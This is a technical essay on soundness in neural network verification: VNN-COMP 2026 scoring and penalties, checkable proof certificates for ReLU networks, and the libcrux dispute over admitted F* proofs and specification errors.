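A VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. According to the *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026), the organisers planned to settle the rules by May 1, collect new benchmarks by May 8, have the competing teams vote on them on May 29 and start running the tools on June 30. A benchmark joins the regular track, which decides the main ranking, if at least half of the teams vote for it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into an extended track.

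The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon servers. Each team picks one of three server types, which cost about the same but differ in how much they rely on graphics chips. The team also supplies scripts that install and start its tool. All networks come in the ONNX format, and all properties in the VNN-LIB format.

VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes the parsing problems of version 1.0 and can express more. Benchmark authors sometimes changed their networks to work around the old version's limits. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about a controller for taxiing aircraft, has extra connections that copy the network's inputs to its outputs, because the property has to compare the two. A benchmark about power grids has the power flow equations built into its networks, because VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines. Version 2.0 allows nonlinear formulas and properties that involve several networks. In 2026, every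 regular benchmark came in both versions, and four of the six extended ones came only in the new version. The organisers want to move fully to version 2.0 next year.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, a penalty the organisers raised in 2023. An "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, counting negative totals as 0.

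One mistake can therefore lower a tool's score much more on a small benchmark than on a large one. In 2025, CORA gave 11 right answers and one wrong answer on a benchmark with 12 problems, and scored 0. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 problems, a single mistake would lower the leading tool's score by less than two points out of 100.

The participants largely run the contest. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also entered tools, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. This is less worrying because the organisers publish the benchmarks, the scoring scripts and every tool's answers, so anyone who suspects favouritism can recalculate the ranking.

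### Who has to prove what

The organisers usually don't know the right answers. If one tool returns UNSAT and another returns SAT, the organisers require the tool that returned SAT to provide a counterexample. They run the network on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool reported. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that found it earns 10 points and every tool that returned UNSAT loses 150. If no tool provides a valid counterexample, UNSAT counts as correct, even if only one tool returned it.

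This is a sensible way to settle disputes, because a counterexample is much easier to check than an unexplained proof. It also gives each team a reason to look for its rivals' mistakes, since a counterexample can take far more points from a rival than it adds to the team's own score.

But a tool is penalized only if it is caught, and the chance of that may be much smaller than the chance of being wrong. Suppose a tool can't decide a problem and returns UNSAT anyway, and the chance that a rival refutes it is p. The tool can expect 10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p points, which is positive whenever p is below 1/16, or about 6%. There is no sign that any team guesses on purpose. Still, the rules offer little protection against false proofs on problems where rivals rarely find counterexamples.

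### Counterexamples that almost work

Rounding makes it hard to say what counts as a valid counterexample. A tool may find an input that violates the property on its own hardware, but the network may give a slightly different output when the organisers run it. In earlier years, the organisers dealt with this by allowing small violations of the specification.

A tolerance can make a true property look false. If a network returns its input, so y = x, and x may lie between 0 and 1, then the property "y is at most 1" is true. But with a tolerance of 0.000001, a tool could submit x = 1.0000005, which is slightly outside the permitted range and gives an output above 1. The organisers would have to accept both this counterexample and another tool's proof that no counterexample exists.

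Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 contest twice, once with no tolerance, which gave the official ranking, and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. The regular track had 62 penalties under the official scoring and 495 under the other, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

The official version avoided false refutations but rewarded contradictory answers. One benchmark has 200 problems about classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. NNV earned points for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. That makes 219 answers to 200 problems, so for at least 19 problems, both a proof and a counterexample earned points. Apparently, α,β-CROWN's near misses earned points but did not count against NNV. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs became errors. NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 1,900 points to −1,140, which moved it from first place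 to last.

SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, had the same problem. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50 properties, yet CORA earned points for proving 18 of them.

Ladner and colleagues describe the new rules for 2026:

1. The input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on this input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor.
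3. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool earns 10 points, and any rival that returned UNSAT loses 150.
4. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns 10 points, but its rivals lose nothing.
5. If the output misses by more than that, the tool that submitted the counterexample loses 150 points.

Under these rules, the input 1.0000005 from the example above would fail at the first step. But contradictory answers can still both earn points, and at least one pair did in 2026. On an extended benchmark about cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 problems, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 counterexamples, so each must have refuted a property that α,β-CROWN had proved. No tool received a penalty, presumably because the counterexamples were near misses.

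Ladner and colleagues call the new rules a compromise. A proof about exact arithmetic and a near miss in floating point may each be right about a slightly different network, so such a dispute may have no single right answer. But the rules do not penalize a false proof if competing verifiers find only near misses.

### What the 2026 penalties mean

The regular track had 3,373 problems, and the highest possible score was 2,400.

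| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
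| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP. Its 963 correct answers there earned 9,630 points, but the penalties took away 12,900, leaving a total of −3,270, which was scored as 0. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 89 on this benchmark and beaten PyRAT to third place by about one point. However, 65 errors were enough to reduce its score to 0, so the other 21 did not lower it further.

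Most of these 86 penalties may be for invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. In 2025, NeuralSAT had no penalties on safeNLP under either scoring method, and the two reports list the same version of its code. nnenum also went from no penalties on safeNLP to 54. Perhaps both tools submitted inputs just outside the permitted region, which the organisers accepted in 2025 but rejected under the stricter rules. This is only a guess, because the 2026 problems were a new random selection and nnenum's code had changed.

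The evidence is clearer for Agate, the tool with the counterexample bug. It earned points for 254 proofs but for no counterexamples. On safeNLP it received 661 penalties, one fewer than the 662 properties that the two leading tools refuted. A tool that finds counterexamples but writes them out incorrectly would get results like these. On the NN4Sys benchmark, no tool had a valid counterexample, so Agate's one penalty there can't have been for a false proof.

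Agate accounts for 84% of penalties in the regular track, so the total is a poor measure of how often verifiers prove false properties. The organisers could easily fix this by reporting false proofs and invalid counterexamples in separate columns.

### False proofs that the contest can miss

A tool with no penalties may still have made mistakes that nobody could catch. In 2026, no tool found a valid counterexample on four of the regular benchmarks, which together have 484 problems, or about one in seven, so any tool could have returned UNSAT on all of them without losing a point.

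This happened with Marabou's unsound vision-transformer proofs in 2023, the year it finished second overall. The scoring system did not detect the mistake. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) credits a rival team, α,β-CROWN, with the discovery in a footnote.

ACT put the organisers in a similar position in 2026 with its 200 proofs on the same benchmark. There is some reason to doubt these proofs, because the best tool in 2025 proved only 125 properties and ACT is not especially strong on other image classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for instance, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

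But ACT could be right. Most of the 200 properties may well be true, given how the α,β-CROWN team filtered the benchmark, and ACT may have a method that suits transformers. The competition results don't settle the question. A valid counterexample to any of the 200 properties would show that ACT made a mistake. Confirming all 200 proofs would require proof certificates or another sound verifier that could prove the same properties.

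The claim also affects the other tools' scores. Because ACT set the maximum, α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 on this benchmark instead of 100. α,β-CROWN still won the contest, but in a closer year an unchecked claim like this could decide the winner.

Benchmark authors can reduce the problem by leaving some false properties in. The α,β-CROWN team did this for CIFAR-100, keeping known counterexamples for about 18% of the problems to catch unsound tools. These are probably the problems that exposed NNV in the alternative scoring for 2025.

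A tool can also earn full marks without proving anything, because the organisers score the answer and not the method. SobolBox, whose UNSAT answers come from testing, scored 100 on two benchmarks in 2026, LinearizeNN and one that uses a special type of network with only two inputs. Its answers there were probably right, since several other verifiers also solved every problem.

SobolBox was much less reliable on safeNLP in 2025, but the official scoring barely reflected this. It earned points for 795 proofs on 1,080 problems and scored 64.4 for the benchmark, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the properties. When the organisers allowed the small tolerance, they counted another 382 of SobolBox's proofs as errors, and its score fell to 0.

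NNV and n2v also include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees, which their developers added to handle larger networks. VNN-COMP has no separate verdict for "probably true". Adding one would let such tools compete openly and show users which UNSAT answers come from a proof.

Agreement between tools gives only limited reassurance, because the tools aren't fully independent. For example, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use the auto_LiRPA library, and several entrants use Gurobi. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench partly because VNN-COMP relies on tools to check each other.

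### How SV-COMP checks the evidence

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), a larger and older contest for tools that verify ordinary programs, handles the problem differently. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* describes a benchmark set of 36,402 tasks for C programs. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected result, so the organisers can recognise a false proof even if no other tool finds the bug.

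The expected results can be wrong, so the organisers run the tools several times before the final evaluation and show the results to everyone. Participants can then repair their tools or report faulty tasks. They can also challenge tasks after the final run, and the organisers exclude any task they have to change at that stage.

SV-COMP also asks verifiers for evidence, called a witness. When a verifier finds a bug, the witness describes how to reach it. When a verifier proves a program correct, the witness can contain facts that help another tool repeat the proof. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 1 until i reaches 10, and the program must never use an i above 10. A useful witness would state that i is at most 10 at the start of every iteration. Another tool can check this fact without having to find it first. The fact holds at the start because i is 0, and it continues to hold because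 the loop adds 1 only when i is below 10.

Separate programs called validators examine the witnesses. Sixteen validators for C processed 229,118 witnesses from the verifiers in 2026. The organisers also test the validators on 135 handwritten witnesses. A validator may be a complex program that does a lot of reasoning itself, so it is not necessarily as trustworthy as the small proof checkers that SAT solvers use. But a false proof now has to get past a second tool that can examine the reasons for it.

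Even SV-COMP can't do this for every kind of proof. It has no correctness witnesses for memory safety or data races, or for its categories of programs that rely heavily on arrays or floating-point numbers. The lack of witnesses for arrays and floating-point numbers would matter for neural networks, which consist almost entirely of floating-point calculations on arrays. SV-COMP's organisers can still compare verdicts in these categories with the expected results, which VNN-COMP's organisers don't do even for benchmarks where they know the answers.

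### What the organisers hope to achieve

VNN-COMP's organisers present the contest as a way to compare tools fairly and bring researchers together, not as certification that a tool is sound. They also argue that common formats and automatic installation make the tools easier for other people to use. A company that wants to verify a network can write its property once and try several tools on it, which would have been much harder when every tool had its own input format.

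The contest has also improved since 2025. The organisers introduced the stricter rules for counterexamples within a year of discovering the problem. They have released the evaluation software, so teams can test a tool on their own servers before submitting it. This should catch some last-minute bugs like Agate's and save the organisers money.

Progress on false proofs has been slower. The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues included the idea of scoring tools against known answers, but the contest had still not adopted it a year later. The 2025 and 2026 reports also both list "more rigorous soundness evaluation" and less tuning of tools to particular benchmarks as ideas for future contests.

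The most important change would be to require a proof with every UNSAT answer, as the SAT Competition does in its main track. The organisers describe this as a longer-term goal and have not set a date. They would need proof formats and checkers that work for many different verifiers. Tools would probably solve fewer problems at first, because answers without proofs would no longer earn points.

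## Checkable proofs for neural networks

A neural network verifier can often justify an UNSAT verdict with a list of numbers that a small program can check. A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations. If these equations contradict the conditions in the query, a short proof of the contradiction always exists.

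### The Farkas lemma

Suppose someone wants two numbers x and y such that x + y is at most 1, x is at least 1 and y is at least 1. No such numbers exist, and a simple way to prove it is to write every condition with "≤" and add them up:

1. x + y ≤ 1
2. −x ≤ −1
3. −y ≤ −1

The left sides add to 0 and the right sides to −1, so any solution would make 0 ≤ −1 true. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1), which means the proof uses each condition once. If the first condition were 2x + 2y ≤ 3, the multipliers (1, 2, 2) would give the same contradiction.

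The Farkas lemma guarantees that this method works for linear inequalities. For any system Ax ≤ b, either some x satisfies every inequality or there are nonnegative multipliers w such that wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0, but not both. In the second case, multiplying the inequalities by w and adding them cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ wᵀb, which is false because wᵀb is negative. The lemma excludes negative multipliers because they would reverse an inequality, but a proof may multiply an equation by any number.

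Finding the multipliers can take a solver a lot of computation, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker relies only on the easier half of the lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. The harder half matters to developers because it guarantees that a certificate exists for every true contradiction.

### A tree of cases

The lemma doesn't apply directly to a whole ReLU network because ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases and certify each one. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a network with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Its first neuron computes f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its second computes y = ReLU(−2f). The verifier has to show that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

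| Case | What the case adds | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1, so x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 |
| First neuron on, second off | y = 0 | The query requires y ≥ 0.25 |
| Both neurons on | f = x₁ − x₂ and −2f ≥ 0 | −2f = −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −2 |

The first case needs only the multipliers (1, 1, 1) again, because x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ −2 and x₂ ≤ 1 add up to 0 ≤ −1. The last case uses each of the two input bounds twice.

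The proof is a tree. Each branching point splits one neuron into "on" and "off", and each leaf holds the multipliers for one case. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right problem, that every split covers both states of a neuron in the network, and that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction. Checking the splits would expose a verifier that skips even one subproblem, a fault that SoundnessBench detected only when it was severe.

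The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so verifiers try to avoid splits by tightening the bounds on each neuron. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5. Some of these deductions depend on how ReLU behaves and don't follow from adding inequalities. For those, the proof records the new bound as a lemma and the rule that justifies it, and the checker needs a fixed list of permitted rules.

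### Marabou's proofs

Isac, Barrett and their colleagues extended Marabou to produce this kind of proof. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could do so. Marabou already used the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, which can supply the multipliers as it runs.

The test of Marabou's proof production used the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons each, with four properties per network. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 problems, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per problem. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the problem.

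The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 problems. It rejected 77 leaves across the other 16, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. The team passed these leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that none had a solution. Marabou's verdicts on these leaves were therefore correct, although its proofs were not. SMT solvers are very slow on whole networks, but they can check single leaves quickly because each is a much easier problem.

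The true overhead may be higher than 5.7%. The team had not yet written proof support for all of Marabou's bound-tightening methods, so it switched the unsupported ones off. Marabou also simplified each problem before the proof began, and the checker could have missed a mistake in that step.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marabou's proofs can still be "extremely large". Much of their size comes from lemmas that Marabou learned but never needed. The paper's method starts at each leaf, finds the bounds that that leaf's multipliers rely on, and traces them back to the lemmas that produced them. It can then delete the other lemmas. The best version reduced proof size by an average of 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to verification time.

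### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program, so it can have bugs and rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a replacement written in Imandra, a proof assistant for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and the team proved that it accepts a proof tree only if the original problem has no solution.

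The proof has two main steps. At a leaf, valid multipliers rule out a solution, by the easy half of the Farkas lemma. At a split, any solution to the larger problem must also solve one of the two smaller ones, so if neither smaller problem has a solution, the larger one has none. This reasoning continues up the tree to the original problem.

The tests used two small networks, one with 137 ReLU neurons that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that steers a robot. Marabou produced 506 proofs. The team ran the checker on the 456 that were smaller than 5 MB, and it accepted them all.

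| Average time per problem | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the problem | 5.40 seconds | 5.62 seconds |
| C++ checker | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 seconds | 26.72 seconds |

The verified checker took over four times as long as Marabou took to solve the problem, although checking a proof should be easier than finding one. The team suspects that the main causes are exact arithmetic and simple list-based data structures. Better data structures might make the checker much faster.

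The experiments also left out Marabou's ReLU lemmas, which are important for larger problems. The team had written Imandra rules for checking these lemmas but had not proved the rules sound. The theorem starts from the equations Marabou works with, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in translating the network file into those equations.

### Proofs that record only the cases

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, the developers of NeuralSAT, leave more of the work to the checker. Their paper *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* introduced a format called APTP that lists the cases but not the multipliers. The entry for a case might state only that neuron 4 is on and neuron 2 is off. The checker reads the network file, writes out the equations for that case, and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to confirm that they have no solution.

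This keeps the files compact, and a verifier can produce them just by logging its splits. The team added the format to NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and tested the checker on 400 true properties of 16 networks, which had 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. With a limit of 1,000 seconds for solving and checking together, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 problems, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70.

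Those totals also depend on how fast each verifier is. A fairer comparison used 54 problems that Marabou had verified. Marabou's checker needed 204 seconds on average and the APTP checker nine. (The team's slides give these figures as medians, but the columns for the mean and the median must be the wrong way round.)

The checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs from NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, depending on the verifier and its settings. The team reports no false verdicts among the rest and attributes the failures to leaves that were too hard to solve. NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves and α,β-CROWN's averaged 230, but NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check.

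The leaves can be hard because the format lets the verifier leave many neurons undecided, and Gurobi then has to split them itself. In the extreme case, a proof could be a single leaf, and checking it would mean solving the whole problem again. An APTP checker is therefore closer to a second verifier than to the simple checkers that SAT solvers use.

The checker has only about 800 lines of code, but the trusted base also includes the solver Gurobi. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors in Gurobi. They also examined a simplified version of the checker with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program. They assumed Gurobi was correct, and the analysis didn't cover every path.

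Even so, an independent second calculation could probably have exposed the average-pooling bug that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared, provided the checker handled pooling correctly. The checker currently supports only fairly simple ReLU networks. The tests also left out the ACAS Xu problems because verifiers could solve them without splitting any neurons.

### Proofs about a smaller network

Some verifiers save time by replacing the network with a smaller, less precise one. Suppose two neurons each have outputs between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer adds twice the first output to three times the second. The verifier can delete the two neurons and replace their contribution with "some number between 0 and 5". The smaller network allows every output that the original can produce, and possibly others. If none of these outputs violates the property being checked, the original network satisfies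 it.

A certificate for the smaller network doesn't show that the replacement was valid, so Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part proof in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One part shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and the other shows that its outputs include all those of the original. They plan to use Marabou for the first part and the verifier CORA to build the smaller network.

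The procedure first runs the verifier on the smaller network without producing a proof. If the verifier finds a counterexample that doesn't work on the original network, the procedure makes the smaller network more precise and tries again. It produces a proof only after the verifier returns UNSAT, to avoid certifying failed attempts.

Elboher and colleagues expect much shorter proofs because the number of cases depends heavily on the number of neurons. This is plausible, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave the evaluation for later, so there are no network sizes, proof sizes or running times yet to test it against.

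### Proving the rules instead of each verdict

An alternative to certifying each verdict is to prove once that a verifier's mathematical rules are correct for every network. ProveSound, the method in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, does this for the rules of bound propagation. Developers write the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow. ProveSound uses an SMT solver to look for neuron values that lie within their ranges before an operation but produce a result outside the computed range.

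DeepPoly, a widely used verification method, has a typical rule for ReLU. If the input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(x) is at most u(x − l)/(u − l). For x between −1 and 2, this upper bound is 2(x + 1)/3, a straight line that meets ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between. To check the rule, the solver searches for values of l, u and x that break it. A result of UNSAT means there are none.

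The faulty subtraction rule from the first section would fail this test, because the solver would find two values whose difference lies outside the computed range.

Covering every possible network is harder because a bound in DeepPoly can refer to neurons in any earlier layer. ProveSound therefore uses symbols to represent whatever part of a network a rule might involve. If each rule is sound, applying them one after another is also sound, however many layers the network has.

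But engineers run libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN, which developers wrote separately from any ConstraintFlow specification. These are large programs in general-purpose languages, and the ProveSound team considers ordinary program verifiers such as Dafny unsuitable for them. A programmer can therefore implement a proven rule incorrectly, as happened with the average-pooling bug.

Proving the bounding rules also doesn't rule out rounding errors in the verifier or a branch-and-bound search that misses a case. A complete certificate, checked in exact arithmetic, would expose either fault if it led to a false verdict. Neither approach covers rounding in the deployed network. But ProveSound adds nothing to the running time and can catch a mathematical error before anyone writes the code. The two approaches work well together, since a checker could use rules that ProveSound has already verified.

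### What proofs would cost the fastest verifiers

α,β-CROWN owes much of its speed to graphics chips. Ladner and colleagues describe how it combines branch and bound with bound propagation in PyTorch and CUDA, two standard software tools for such chips. It can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

A verifier of this kind doesn't need the simplex method, so it doesn't produce Farkas multipliers as Marabou does. But it chooses a slope for the linear bounds on each uncertain neuron, and these slopes could serve a similar purpose in a certificate if the verifier saved them for every subproblem it proves.

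The amount of data could be large. For example, storing one four-byte number for each neuron in a network of 3,920 neurons would take about 16 KB per subproblem, or over 300 MB for a batch of 20,000 subproblems, and a hard problem may need many batches. A complete certificate would also have to justify the ranges of neurons in earlier layers, which could multiply the total.

Checkable proofs require extra time as well as storage. Elboher and colleagues point out that developers have to disable any optimisation that the proof format doesn't support, which slows the verifier down. A checker with exact arithmetic would also reject some correct verdicts because of rounding in the verifier's bounds, as happened with Marabou's 77 leaves. Developers could solve those cases again with a more precise tool, but this takes longer.

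*TorchLean* (2026) describes a compromise that leaves the fast verifier mostly unchanged. TorchLean is a framework for defining neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted, importing the bounds or certificates they produce and checking them with a small program. Its developers are also rebuilding α,β-CROWN's full method inside Lean, but that work is unfinished.

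Certificates are also least available for the networks where they would be most useful. Marabou's proofs and APTP are for networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues explain that functions such as tanh are harder because verifiers approximate them, and Marabou doesn't produce proofs for its approximations. All of Marabou's false proofs on SoundnessBench were for tanh networks or transformers. These formats also couldn't settle the doubts about ACT's vision-transformer proofs.

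If VNN-COMP required proofs soon, the easiest option would be to ask for APTP files on its ReLU benchmarks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can already write them, but the organisers would have to trust Gurobi and allow time to solve the leaves again. Requiring multipliers as well would remove the need to trust Gurobi, but the GPU verifiers would need substantial changes and would probably solve fewer problems within the time limit.

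## The libcrux dispute: verified code whose proofs were not all checked

A proof protects users only if somebody checks it and it proves the right statement. In February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software argued that parts of libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library, met neither condition. Cryspen, the company that developed libcrux, had described most of it as formally verified. None of the proof errors that Symbolic Software reported came from a bug in a solver or a proof assistant.

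Cryspen's developers write newer algorithms in the programming language Rust. Their tool hax translates the code into F*, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. Someone also writes a specification in F* that describes mathematically what the official standard requires. Like Dafny, F* uses an SMT solver, in this case Z3, to prove that the code matches the specification.

### Flaws outside the verified code

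The first serious problem was in code that nobody had verified. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures on two machines from the same starting data. Some ARM processors lack an instruction that the library uses, and the replacement code passed the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), this led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

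Symbolic's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), first published on February 5, describes five more flaws. One was in hpke-rs, a Cryspen library for encrypting messages. Each message needs a number that never repeats under the same key, but hpke-rs tracked it with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages the counter would return to zero, and an attacker could begin to recover the encrypted text. Another flaw let a single malformed message crash a program. The verified decryption routine correctly returned an error, but an unverified wrapper around it stopped the program, and the line that would have passed the error on was commented out.

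Symbolic concedes that formal verification is not designed to catch bugs like these five. It objected to Cryspen using a verified core to advertise the whole library.

Cryspen released fixes and, in its advisory for hpke-rs, credited Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic with first reporting the overflow. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) later gave a group of the libcrux flaws a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, entirely because they affect availability, for example by causing crashes.

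### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He writes that verification can eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, which lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. It doesn't make a library free of bugs, and he says he and his colleagues have always explained this to users.

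His main evidence is HACL*, an older library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified F* code, which a compiler turns into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C are unverified connecting code. Most of the bugs reported in nine years of use were in this connecting code. Twice, the team found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs.

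Bhargavan took the blame for the ARM bug, which he had introduced in code that his test machines never ran. He stressed that libcrux was a young, pre-release library and not yet fully verified. Users also had to trust hax, F* and the Rust compiler. But he wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that he would be very interested to hear of one that verification should have caught.

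Symbolic published its answer the same day.

### A constant copied from the line above

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports three errors, all in libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM. Two computers can use ML-KEM, a standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, to agree on a secret key.

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses each number to d bits and later expands it again. The standard defines the expansion of x as 3329x/2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so a programmer has to add 2^(d−1), half the divisor, to 3329x before dividing. The correct formula is therefore (3329x + 2^(d−1))/2^d, rounded down.

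The specification added 1,664 instead. That is the right number for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the compression function is directly above in the same file. The author seems to have used the same constant for both.

| d | x | Specification in libcrux | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

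For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification computes 1664/2 = 832, while the correct formula gives ½, which rounds down to 0. ML-KEM uses d = 1 to turn each message bit into a number, so the error is in a part of the algorithm that is used.

The Rust code used the right formula, so users of the library got correct results. Only the mathematical description of those results was wrong.

Symbolic claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for the five values of d that matter. This is true for four of them, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

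The second error is a missing conversion. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form because that is faster, and it has to convert the product back before adding ordinary polynomials to it. Encryption does this twice, but the specification left out the conversion once. Again, the Rust code and the English comment beside it were correct. Symbolic traces both errors to the first version of the specification file, from August 2024, so they had been there for 18 months.

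The third error was a false lemma about a libcrux function that reads 12-bit numbers. These numbers can be as large as 4,095, but the lemma stated that every result fits in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit version of the function without changing the 1 to a 12. The change that introduced the error was titled "deserialize_10/12: remove admit".

### Why no tool complained

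To "admit" a statement in F* means to accept it without proof. Developers routinely do this while they work so that one unfinished proof doesn't hold up everything that depends on it. They also admit statements whose proofs are slow to check, to avoid waiting for them after every small change.

According to Symbolic, the libcrux build files listed slow modules and set VERIFY_SLOW_MODULES to "no" by default. With that setting, F* admitted every module on the list without sending any of their formulas to Z3. The false lemma was in one of these modules. Symbolic searched the repository and found no script or automated test that changed the setting to "yes".

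The two specification errors went undetected for a similar reason. The module that should have linked the Rust encryption code to the specification was on a list of modules that the build always admitted. Yet Cryspen's status page had "yes" for this module in all three columns, including correctness. The page also had "yes" in all three columns for the module with the false lemma, although a comment at the top of that file marked it "Lax", meaning F* had not checked the proofs.

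A full check would almost certainly have exposed all three errors. Z3 cannot prove a false lemma unless it has a soundness bug or starts from false assumptions. It also cannot prove that correct code matches an incorrect specification, since the two give different answers. The developers therefore could not have finished the proofs, and the failure would have led them to the wrong constant. This contradicts Symbolic's claim that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct "against the wrong mathematical definition".

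This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that any proposed change "must reverify all the code before being merged". Both accounts could be accurate if Cryspen's automated test ran F* on every module with the default settings. F* would then have processed the admitted modules without reporting an error, so the test would have passed.

### Errors in the signature code

Symbolic then examined libcrux's implementation of ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, in *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026). The missing proofs mattered more here because the running code was also wrong.

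An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and a verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. In the smallest version of the standard, every number must be below 130,994, but a misplaced factor of two raised libcrux's limit to 262,066. The format can't represent anything above 131,072, so this check could never reject a signature. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected. libcrux used the correct limit when it created signatures.

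Symbolic found 27 ML-DSA modules, mostly for arithmetic and encoding, on the list of modules F* was supposed to verify. The top-level code for signing and checking signatures was on the admitted list. Cryspen corrected the limit on March 4, along with a second flaw in the running code.

Symbolic also reported a faulty definition in the ML-DSA proofs. It was supposed to multiply x by y but multiplied x by itself. An annotation hid the definition from Z3, so Z3 relied on a handful of unproved assumptions about how the function behaves, and these described ordinary multiplication.

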